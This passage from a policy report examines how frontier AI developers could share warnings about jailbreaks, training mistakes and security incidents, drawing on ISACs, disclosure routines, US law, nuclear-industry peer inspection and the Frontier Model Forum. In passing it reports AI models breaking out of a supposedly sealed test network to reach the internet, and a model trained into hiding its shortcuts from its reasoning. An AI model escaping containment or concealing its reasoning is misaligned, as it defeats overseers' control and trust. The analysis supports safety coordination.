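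5. If other industries are at risk, the ISAC alerts their centres and the government.

The developer could easily send the jailbreak to an ISAC, but the analysts would struggle to check it. They would need accounts with four developers and permission to ask the models for help with attacks, since such requests would normally get a user suspended. Members would also find the jailbreak hard to block. Security software can reject a known internet address automatically, but an attacker can keep rewording a jailbreak, so somebody has to understand why it works to block it.

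Most members of an existing ISAC couldn't fix the problem. A bank that hears about the jailbreak can watch for more attacks, but only the four developers can change their models. The alert would go to hundreds of companies, any of which could leak it, to reach the few that need the details.

### What the Traffic Light Protocol allows

A sender can limit how far a warning spreads by labelling it with a colour. Security teams in many countries use the same set of labels, the Traffic Light Protocol. FIRST, an international association of such teams, maintains the current version, which dates from 2022. The developer could use the labels to divide its warning into parts:

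| Label | Who may see the information | Part of the jailbreak warning |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who received it from the sender | The exact text that defeats the safeguards |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | How the method works and how to test for it |
| AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | Advice for businesses that build products on the models |
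| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | A notice that the method works on several models |
| CLEAR | Anyone | A summary, once the developers have improved their safeguards |

The labels are quick to use because nobody has to negotiate terms for each message. But they have no legal force unless the parties have signed an agreement that gives them some. They also restrict only who may see a warning, so developers would still need an agreement on how recipients may use it, like the Frontier Model Forum's.

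The strictest label, RED, can slow a repair because a security contact who receives the text can't show it to the engineer who maintains the safeguards without first asking the sender. AMBER+STRICT avoids this, but the competitor may then include the text in the training data for its next safeguard, and staff and contractors who never saw the label could read it there years later.

### Private notice, time to fix, publication

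Security researchers who find a flaw in another company's software usually follow a routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure:

1. The finder tells the vendor privately and explains how to reproduce the flaw.
2. The vendor confirms it and starts on a fix, and the two agree on a publication date. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days by default. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, allows 45.
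3. An authorised organisation, often the vendor itself, gives the flaw a CVE number, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one. CVE-2021-44228, for example, is a flaw in the open-source component Log4j that caused a worldwide scramble in 2021. MITRE runs the numbering programme with US government funding.
4. On the agreed date the vendor publishes the fix and a list of the affected versions, and customers install the update.

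If the vendor does nothing, the finder can publish the flaw anyway, which gives the vendor a reason to hurry. When several vendors' products have the same flaw, CERT/CC can bring the vendors into one private case and publish for all of them at once.

This routine suits faults in the ordinary software around a model, such as the one that OpenAI reported to JFrog in July 2026. Private notice works well for the jailbreak, but there may be no patch to wait for. A developer can add a filter that catches the known wording, or retrain the model to refuse, which takes longer and may make it refuse legitimate requests too. Neither is certain to remove the flaw. If the jailbreak still works once in 100 tries, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who makes 100 attempts has a 37% chance of seeing no successes and wrongly concluding that the fix worked.

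A company that runs its own AI model can fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas customers of ordinary software may take months to install an update. But if one of the affected models is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it, copies already downloaded will still have the flaw.

CVE numbers are poorly suited to the jailbreak. A number normally refers to a flaw in a particular product, so four separately built models would probably need four numbers, with nothing in them to show that the same method works on all four. The system is also short of resources. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that NIST now adds context to only some of the flaws it lists. He blamed cuts in staff and funding.

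A mistake in training fits this routine even less well. If a developer accidentally penalises its model's written reasoning, it is both the finder and the vendor, so no outsider can set a deadline. Competitors that made the same mistake also can't install a fix, because they may have to repeat part of the training. But the developer could still set a deadline itself, by privately sending competitors a test for the mistake and announcing that it will publish in 30 days.

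### What the 2015 Act protects

Companies that share warnings in the United States rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator can be a malicious internet address, a security vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control, according to *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. A defensive measure is anything that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a filter rule.

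Companies may share both with the government and with each other. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists what they get in return:

- They are not liable for sharing the information or for monitoring their own systems to find it.
- Competitors can exchange it without breaking antitrust law. US authorities had already said in 2014 that such exchanges were unlikely to cause antitrust problems.
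- Journalists and rivals can't obtain it from the government through public-records requests.
- Sharing a trade secret or legally privileged material doesn't end its protection.
- Federal agencies may use the information only for cybersecurity purposes.

Before sharing, a company must remove any personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat. For the jailbreak, the developer would have to delete private details the user typed into the conversation, but it could keep the user's internet address if that would help others recognise the attacker.

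Whether the Act covers an AI warning depends on how closely the event resembles a computer attack. The open test network at Irregular was an ordinary security vulnerability, so it probably qualifies. A jailbreak that produces working attack code is arguably a method of defeating a security control. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon is a harder case, because it endangers people without harming a computer system. A training mistake that nobody exploited probably doesn't qualify.

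Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI, but that Congress should add terms for threats such as distillation attacks, in which somebody copies a model by training another on its answers. Until Congress does, a cautious lawyer could delay warnings specific to AI.

### Two lapses and a deadline in December 2026

Congress gave the Act a ten-year term and has not agreed on a long-term renewal. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* describe the later extensions:

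| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force for its original term |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a short extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed again |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force, with protection backdated to the first lapse |
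| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a temporary funding law |

A long-term renewal has support from both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked it. He wants an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. According to Roll Call, his Democratic counterpart accused him of confusing the Act with the government's cybersecurity agency, which is also abbreviated CISA.

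At the start of December 2026, the Act was days from expiring. The House had included an extension through 2035 in its annual defence bill, along with a definition of AI, MeriTalk reported. A House AI bill from June would also renew the Act. On 3 December, the Senate's majority leader started work on a package that would fund the government and might include the defence bill (Richman 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). The text was still under negotiation. Representative Joe Courtney expected temporary funding to continue into March, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*. Earlier funding laws also extended the Act, so another short extension seems more likely than a third lapse, though it isn't guaranteed.

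The lapses are a weak test of how much legal protection matters, because companies that already had contracts and contacts could reasonably expect Congress to restore the law within weeks. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* found that the 2025 lapse seemed to have had little effect on sharing. Daniel had not seen much change either, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. AI developers are closer to those organisations, since they are still building their sharing habits.

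### Ten million indicators from a few sources

The Act also required the Department of Homeland Security to set up a way of receiving threat information from companies. CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, runs the resulting service, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which started in 2016. It is free, and it passes indicators between computers in a standard format. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these figures:

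| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,732,389 | 188 |
| 2018 | 4,407,831 | 252 |
| 2019 | 4,584,463 | 268 |
| 2020 | 12,041,366 | 304 |
| 2021 | 9,888,099 | 150 |
| 2022 | 809,844 | 135 |
| 2023 | 1,052,596 | 88 |
| 2024 | 10,281,582 | 105 |

The number of indicators fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. One federal participant accounts for most of the decline, although FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* connected it to poor outreach. Between 2021 and 2022 the total dropped by 9.1 million, and that participant, which had supplied about 9 million, stopped sharing.

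The recovery in 2024 also came mostly from one participant, a cybersecurity platform that joined that March and added more than 4 million items to each of the service's two main collections. Without it, the total would have been under 2.3 million.

Hardly anyone else contributed. DHS OIG found that only 2 of the 188 participants shared any indicators with CISA in 2017, and only 9 of 252 did in 2018. Gordon and colleagues' model of free riding predicts this, since participants received the whole feed whether or not they contributed. Lack of staff is another explanation. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) describes smaller companies and agencies that could email a written report but didn't have the staff to convert it into the required format. Some federal bodies also worried about who would see their information, because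 foreign organisations received some of the feeds.

Much of what did arrive was hard to use. Of 17 participants who gave feedback for the 2020 review, 11 said the indicators lacked the context needed to decide how to respond, and 5 called the service effective or helpful. An entry might give an internet address without explaining why it was dangerous or whether it still was. The 2022 review found that some indicators pointed to harmless systems, so a company that trusted the feed could block legitimate traffic. CISA's staff couldn't confirm how many indicators they had shared in 2019 and 2020, so the totals in the table are approximate at best.

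CISA put the cost of running the feed at about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. That could still be good value if the feed stopped a few serious attacks, but the reviews don't measure how many it prevented.

The main lesson for AI developers is that the number of reports is a poor measure of a sharing scheme. To discourage free riding, the Cyber Threat Alliance requires members to contribute a minimum amount of intelligence. A similar quota for jailbreaks would be easy to abuse, because a developer could have a model write 100 variations of a known jailbreak. It would make more sense to ask recipients whether each report led them to check or change something, and to credit contributors for the reports that did.

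### Why banks pay for FS-ISAC

Financial companies in dozens of countries pay FS-ISAC for what AIS provides for free, while AIS lost 65% of its participants between 2020 and 2024. Whether participants pay for a service or leave it is a better sign of its value than a satisfaction survey. The private companies that spoke to DHS OIG for its 2025 review said they found AIS useful, but only 10 of the 135 participants it approached responded, and those that had already left weren't among them.

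Membership fees are imperfect evidence too. US banking regulators recommended in 2014 that banks join FS-ISAC, so some may pay partly to please their supervisors. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own centre, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that ISACs have proved their worth, but it gives no figures and concedes that people considered them ineffective not long ago.

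Still, a bank has good reason to expect more from FS-ISAC than from AIS. The other members run similar systems and face the same criminals, so a warning from one is likely to be relevant to the rest. FS-ISAC's analysts add the explanation that AIS warnings often lacked, and members can ask the sender questions. Frontier developers are also similar to one another, and few enough for their security staff to know each other by name.

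### Proposals for an AI ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an ISAC for AI. The Department of Homeland Security would set it up with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the White House's cyber director. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry.

Progress on the AI information-sharing center has been slow. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a memo setting out several options was still going through the government and that he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. There was still no sign of a launch by early December 2026.

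IT-ISAC opposes a separate ISAC for AI. It argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, that nobody has set up a separate ISAC for phishing, and that existing centres already discuss AI threats with their members. IT-ISAC would lose influence to a new body, but its argument is sound for attacks that criminals carry out with AI. A bank needs to know about a convincing fake invoice whether a person or a model wrote it. The argument is weaker for failures inside AI developers, because most members of an existing ISAC can do nothing about them.

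The government has started other projects that overlap with the proposed centre. In July 2026 it launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which AI companies, software makers and infrastructure operators coordinate their work on security flaws. An official quoted in Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026) said one aim was to stop people from wasting effort on the same flaws. Gold Eagle checks reports of flaws, removes duplicates and sends the reports to vendors through CERT/CC's disclosure platform, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. It handles flaws that AI finds in other software, so a developer whose model had escaped from a test would have little reason to use it. Industry groups say Gold Eagle also depends on the 2015 Act, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

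In October the president announced a task force to coordinate the government's work with AI companies and infrastructure operators. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA, which was supposed to help create the AI ISAC, had no visible role in the task force. In November an AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026), which is based on a Reuters story.

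The non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation wants AI to become an official critical infrastructure sector with CISA in charge, which would give developers access to government threat intelligence and help with incidents. Johnson (2026) reports in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that a former homeland security official expects a fight over who leads. Muncaster (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that an industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, has proposed its own exchange for findings about AI.

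Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among AI security priorities and sixth in cost-effectiveness. But most of these projects aim to protect infrastructure from attacks or repair ordinary software. When OpenAI's staff saw models reaching the internet without permission in May 2026, there was no outside attacker or faulty product to identify, and an AI ISAC built only to track attackers might not have asked for a report. An AI ISAC's founding rules would need to cover failures in a developer's own tests and training as well as attacks, and let the sender share the technical details only with other developers.

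## Nuclear power and chemicals: when firms hold one another to account

An ISAC can warn its members about a problem but can't make them fix it. US nuclear operators put pressure on one another by inspecting and grading each other's plants and making the chief executives responsible for the worst ones explain themselves to their peers. The chemical industry tried to improve its members' behaviour without such inspections and had much less success.

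### The warning that never reached Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost the flow of water that carries heat away from its reactor. Pressure rose until a relief valve opened, as it should have, but it stuck open and cooling water began to escape. A misleading gauge made the operators think the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing it. About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, they stopped the leak by closing a second valve. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the event had no serious consequences.

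Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. On 28 March 1979 its relief valve stuck open too, and the operators again cut back the emergency pumps. This time the leak lasted more than two hours, and the core overheated and was severely damaged. Little radiation escaped, but early estimates put the cost at $1 billion to $1.9 billion. If the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would have survived even with the valve stuck open. Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event, defends the operators in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

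Several people had seen the danger in the 18 months between the two events. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memo urging the company to give operators clear instructions and warning that the same mistake at full power could damage the core. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, raised the risk in January 1978. An engineer at another utility sent Babcock & Wilcox his own analysis that April and waited nine months for a reply. None of these warnings reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Babcock & Wilcox also hadn't told its customers that relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants it supplied. Much like Irregular in 2026, it could see that several customers had the same fault, but the customers could not see each other's.

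A warning might not have helped. At Three Mile Island, reports from other plants went first to analysts with no nuclear background and could take months to reach the right person. The training department held one two-hour class a year on events at other plants. Somebody therefore had to check that plants used the warnings they received.

### How the operators' institute works

In December 1979 the US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit in Atlanta. The utilities fund it, and their chief executives sit on its board. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 per reactor. It now has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with an INPO executive.

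As of 2010, a team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were INPO's permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that visit only. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they also watched its crews handle simulated emergencies. The plant then received a grade from 1 (best) to 5.

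INPO kept the grades from the public, but every November its president met privately with the utilities' chief executives, 26 of them at the time, and showed them the grade of every site. Any executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

A low grade also costs money, because the utilities' mutual insurer can see the grades and charges better plants lower premiums. The insurer requires plant owners to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight, so leaving INPO is not a realistic way to escape a bad grade.

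INPO also reports on events at one or more plants, recommends actions for other plants, and follows up. In April 1986, its president met the heads of Philadelphia Electric after operators at the company's Peach Bottom plant mishandled the reactor's control rods. He complained that the company had not trained the operators on similar events at other plants.

Some member utilities challenged INPO during its first five years, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. INPO gained more authority after a review by senior executives, and it can now escalate a complaint to a company's board.

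### Peach Bottom and the limits of peer pressure

Peach Bottom became a symbol of INPO's power because several of Philadelphia Electric's top executives lost their jobs after INPO criticised them. INPO's own chronology, which the company forwarded to the regulator with a letter from Austin (1988), makes that power look more limited:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds that performance is declining and tells the chief executive |
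| December 1985 | INPO gives the plant its lowest grade, 5 |
| October 1986 | INPO finds some improvement and raises the grade to 4 |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders a shutdown after reports of operators sleeping on shift |
| August 1987 | INPO tells a committee of the company's board that the planned changes probably won't last |
| September 1987 | INPO gives the plant a 5 again |
| December 1987 | The company first refuses to show INPO the records of its internal investigation, then gives in |

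The plant ran for 15 months after receiving the lowest possible grade. INPO had noticed problems with the operators' attitudes, but according to the chronology, the shutdown resulted from the reports of sleeping, not from the grade. The company's internal investigators later heard allegations that nearly all the control room operators had slept or been inattentive at some point. INPO could embarrass the executives and help get them replaced, but the plant kept running until the regulator stopped it.

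INPO has also tried to limit how the regulator uses the industry's data. In a letter to the NRC, INPO (1989) objected to the agency using performance indicators to compare plants and pressure utilities. The objection is a little awkward because INPO does the same thing in front of the chief executives. But a utility may well be less candid about its failures if the figures could get it into trouble with the regulator.

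### Why competitors agreed to inspections

Joseph Rees argued in his 1994 study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, that the accident had shown utilities how much they depended on one another. A well-run company could lose public support, and perhaps its business, because of a mistake at a badly run one, so each had a selfish reason to find the weakest operators and make them improve. INPO's executive told Gallier much the same thing in 2026 about the companies now entering the industry.

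US nuclear plants did improve. Reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, and automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer. In 2020, INPO set out to halve the number of events that could lead to more serious ones within ten years, and its executive says the industry has beaten the target every year.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to INPO. Every US nuclear utility belongs to it, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. The NRC also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, crews gained experience, and some poorly performing plants closed. Starting in the late 1990s, many states deregulated electricity, which gave owners more reason to keep their reactors running. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and the mergers that came with it were associated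 with a 10% increase in operating performance.

Peer inspection has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten through almost the full thickness of the reactor's steel lid. INPO had been inspecting US plants for about two decades by then. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has asked whether an inspector can be impartial when the companies it inspects fund it.

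Even so, INPO probably deserves some of the credit. Its inspectors know the work, its members can't easily ignore a bad grade, and it checks whether those members have learned from events at other plants, which nobody did effectively before 1979.

### Responsible Care, a programme without inspectors

The US chemical industry also had a reputation problem. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and industry polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another.

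In response, the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care in the United States in 1989. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices, such as planning for emergencies and reducing waste. The codes didn't specify how much waste to cut. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and nobody had to verify it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

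The best-known evaluation of Responsible Care is King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). It followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions data that US factories must report to the government. Responsible Care had 130 participating companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

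A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted each by the size of spill that requires an emergency report. For the most toxic chemicals that is one pound, and for isopropyl alcohol it is 5,000 pounds. A pound of the first therefore counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the second. They then worked out how much pollution to expect from a facility with *s* employees, separately for each year and each narrow branch of the industry:

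expected emissions = *a* + *b* × *s* + *c* × *s*²

A facility that emitted more than expected was dirtier than similar ones. King and Lenox averaged the differences between actual and expected emissions across each company's facilities, giving larger ones more weight, and measured whether this score improved from year to year.

Dirtier companies were more likely to belong to the programme, and members improved more slowly than non-members. But the second result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. That test estimates the programme's effect only from companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, so it could easily miss an effect on long-standing members. The safest conclusion is that members improved no faster than non-members, not that membership made them worse.

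The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members cut theirs faster after 1990, while members kept to about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to non-members, but another change around 1990 could also explain their faster cuts.

Their main explanation is that companies could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. A dirty company could join to look clean, and an existing member could relax because outsiders saw only that it was a member. Peer pressure and advice were not enough to prevent this without penalties. This is plausible, but the study can't test it directly because no member faced penalties. There are other possible explanations. For example, if members reported their emissions more carefully, they would have looked dirtier than they were.

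### What changed after the study

By 2002 the association had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme that outsiders verified, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Basta later praised the programme's mandatory compliance and auditing in the trade press as remarkable. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

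Later research on the original programme is more mixed. In two 2013 studies using data up to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members' plants emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable non-member plants. They also found that the programme had reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. The data end before outside auditing could have had much effect, so these studies don't show whether it helped.

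The result on accidents matters more for incident sharing, which is meant to prevent them. It is also compatible with the result on pollution. An explosion is very expensive for the company that has it, so managers have good reason to follow advice on avoiding one. They have less reason to pay for cuts in pollution that few people would notice. Companies may therefore act on one another's lessons without the threat of punishment if ignoring those lessons would mainly hurt themselves.

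### Which conditions hold among AI developers

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because learning that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is itself a lesson. King and Lenox and Rees identify several conditions that helped INPO. The last column below is a judgement about frontier developers at the end of 2026:

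| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies in the 1990s | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common reputation | Present | Present | Partly present: one company's incident raises questions about the others, but customers can switch |
| Few members | Present: 26 utilities in 2010 | Absent: about 180 companies | Present: six in the Frontier Model Forum, though some developers are outside it |
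| No direct competition for customers | Mostly present | Absent | Absent |
| Inspection | Present | Absent | Partly present: some companies invite outside reviewers |
| Sanctions | Present: pressure from peers and boards, and higher premiums | Absent in practice | Absent |
| A regulator behind the scheme | Present | Partly present: the government collected emissions data but didn't enforce the codes | Partly present: some reporting laws, but no US licensing |

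The chemical industry shows that a shared reputation isn't enough to make companies act responsibly. Chemical companies knew that the public blamed all of them when any one had an accident, yet many still did little about their own pollution. AI developers' reputations are less closely tied together than those of nuclear or chemical companies, so the argument that they will police one another out of self-interest is weaker than it was for nuclear power.

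Competition is the hardest condition to change. When INPO began, most utilities had a local monopoly, so an engineer from one could spend two weeks inside another's plant without learning anything that would help take its customers. OpenAI would not let Anthropic's engineers do the same. INPO now has a milder version of this problem. Gallier reports that companies developing new types of reactor compete for investors and want to protect their designs, so INPO is negotiating confidentiality agreements with some of them just to talk.

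An AI scheme would therefore need inspectors who don't work for a competitor. Developers will sometimes let such people in, as Anthropic did when METR spent 11 weeks studying its internal data. But Anthropic had agreed to that review, could redact the published report, and didn't have to face its rivals' chief executives afterwards. INPO inspects plants regularly, whether or not they want it to. A standards body for AI, which some people have proposed, would need similar access for its grades to mean much.

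Creating sanctions might be easier than ending competition. If frontier developers shared an insurer, as Trout and colleagues have suggested, the insurer could charge a company more for ignoring a warning. But an insurer that depends on a few large customers may hesitate to punish one of them, so a regulator would still matter.

King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time they wrote, INPO had shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC only twice, but its members knew it could. AI developers face a weaker threat. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted rules requiring companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. California has since passed its own law, but no federal agency licenses frontier models or can shut one down as the NRC shut down Peach Bottom.

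How much this matters depends on the warning. A developer that learns its sealed test network may be open to the internet has a strong reason to check, because the next intrusion would be its own. It has less reason to repeat an expensive training run because a competitor found that the same method teaches models to hide their reasoning. The damage might never become visible, and the developer could lose its lead during the delay. Voluntary sharing could work well for the first kind of warning, but the second probably needs inspectors and penalties.

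## Channels between developers: the Frontier Model Forum and its alternatives

The Frontier Model Forum runs a private channel that six frontier developers can use to warn one another, but AI has no equivalent of INPO.

### What the members agreed in March 2025

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, partly to create a trusted way of sharing safety information. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum spent about a year working out with the members' experts and lawyers what the companies could tell one another. It also practised on material that members were publishing anyway, such as jailbreaks that Anthropic had found, by alerting researchers at the other companies. In March 2025 it announced that every member had signed a voluntary agreement, in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Members may share information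 in three categories:

| Category | What it covers | Some of the Forum's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to access or manipulate frontier models without permission | Possible attackers, their methods and their technical traces |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, models acting autonomously |

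The agreement allows members to use this information in nine ways, which the Frontier Model Forum listed in May 2026. They may use it to detect threats, improve safeguards, monitor for misuse, test models, find security gaps in their own systems, prepare for incidents, write internal safety policies and do safety research. They may also use it in training, but only for safety, such as generating artificial examples that teach a model to resist a known attack. The limit on training would be hard to enforce, because competitors can't see one another's training data.

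The Forum says it has built legal and technical systems that let members exchange information in confidence, protect their intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. In its public descriptions of these systems, it doesn't explain how quickly a member should send a warning, what happens to a member that misuses a rival's information, or whether a recipient may pass a warning on to a contractor.

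### What the Forum says it has achieved

In February 2026 the Forum reported that members had shared information in the agreed categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols. According to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a harmless or a dangerous purpose, such as a question about how a virus spreads. In May the Forum called the first year's results promising and said sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

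Neither of the Frontier Model Forum's statements includes a case or figure. The US government's free threat feed appeared active until inspectors published figures showing that hardly anyone was contributing. Nobody outside the Forum can check whether it has the same problem, because its statements could be true even if one company had sent nearly all the reports.

Members have good reason to keep a collection of working jailbreaks secret. But the Forum could, without helping attackers, publish how many warnings it passed on each year, how many members sent at least one, how long the warnings took to arrive, and how many led a recipient to change something. The latest update listed on the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page is the May 2026 brief.

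### Whether the agreement covers a developer's own mistakes

The three categories suit attacks by outsiders better than mistakes by developers. Google accidentally applied a penalty that taught a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. A lawyer could call the resulting weakness a vulnerability because it could compromise safety, but a more cautious lawyer could object that all the Forum's examples of vulnerabilities involve somebody trying to defeat a model's safeguards, and that nobody had attacked this model.

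The open test network at Irregular is harder to fit into the Forum's categories. It doesn't match the threats category, which covers people breaking into models, because here the models were breaking into other people's systems. A developer could report its models' behaviour as a capability of concern, since the Forum lists both hacking and autonomy. But other developers most needed to know that a supposedly sealed network was open, which isn't a capability of any model.

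The limits on how members use shared information are less of an obstacle. A member may use it to look for security gaps in its own systems, so Anthropic could have used a private warning from OpenAI to search its logs. Anthropic may not have been allowed to forward the warning to Irregular, which isn't a member.

Members could remove most of this doubt by adding a fourth category for failures in how a developer trains, tests or contains its models, and by letting recipients warn affected suppliers. That would be much quicker than founding a new organisation.

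There is no public sign that members used the channel in July 2026, 16 months after the agreement was announced. Anthropic started its search after OpenAI's public post, while Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute contacted OpenAI directly. Two days after that post, OpenAI's president avoided journalists' questions and the company promised a technical report after its review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The executives who publicly asked for details would have had little reason to do so if they were already getting them through the Forum, though some may have worked for companies outside it. A confidential warning might also have left no public trace.

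### Who is left out

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, does not belong to the Forum, and neither do any startups or smaller companies, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out. No Chinese developer is a member either. In February 2026 the Forum said it would try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier companies, and it was still working on this in May.

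Companies outside the Forum may soon need the same warnings. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional hearing in June 2026 that foreign models now match the abilities of leading US models after about four to six months, down from 12 to 18 (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). On that estimate, foreign developers would match the US models released in July 2026 between November 2026 and January 2027. They would then have to contain models with similar hacking abilities, and might know only what US companies had published about the July escapes.

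### Sharing information about distillation

Members would find it awkward to invite Chinese developers because they use the Forum to exchange information about distillation involving some of those developers. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Companies often do this legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes a form of copying when somebody violates a competitor's terms of service by sending its model huge numbers of questions and training on the replies. The copy can gain much of the original's ability without its safeguards.

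In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude this way, and OpenAI made a similar complaint to Congress about DeepSeek. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate in April that there was strong evidence of the practice. The US companies had not shown how much Chinese progress depended on it.

By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Forum to detect these attempts, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg story published by the Hindustan Times. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Anthropic, Google and the Forum declined to comment.

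Sharing helps because each company may see only part of the copying. If somebody spreads three million questions evenly across three developers, using 10,000 accounts at each, every account sends only 100 questions, which looks normal. If the developers compare records, they may find that the accounts come from the same networks or behave in the same way. They can also compare hashed prompts, which are questions turned into codes that are hard to reverse. When two companies' codes match, they know they received the same question without either revealing it.

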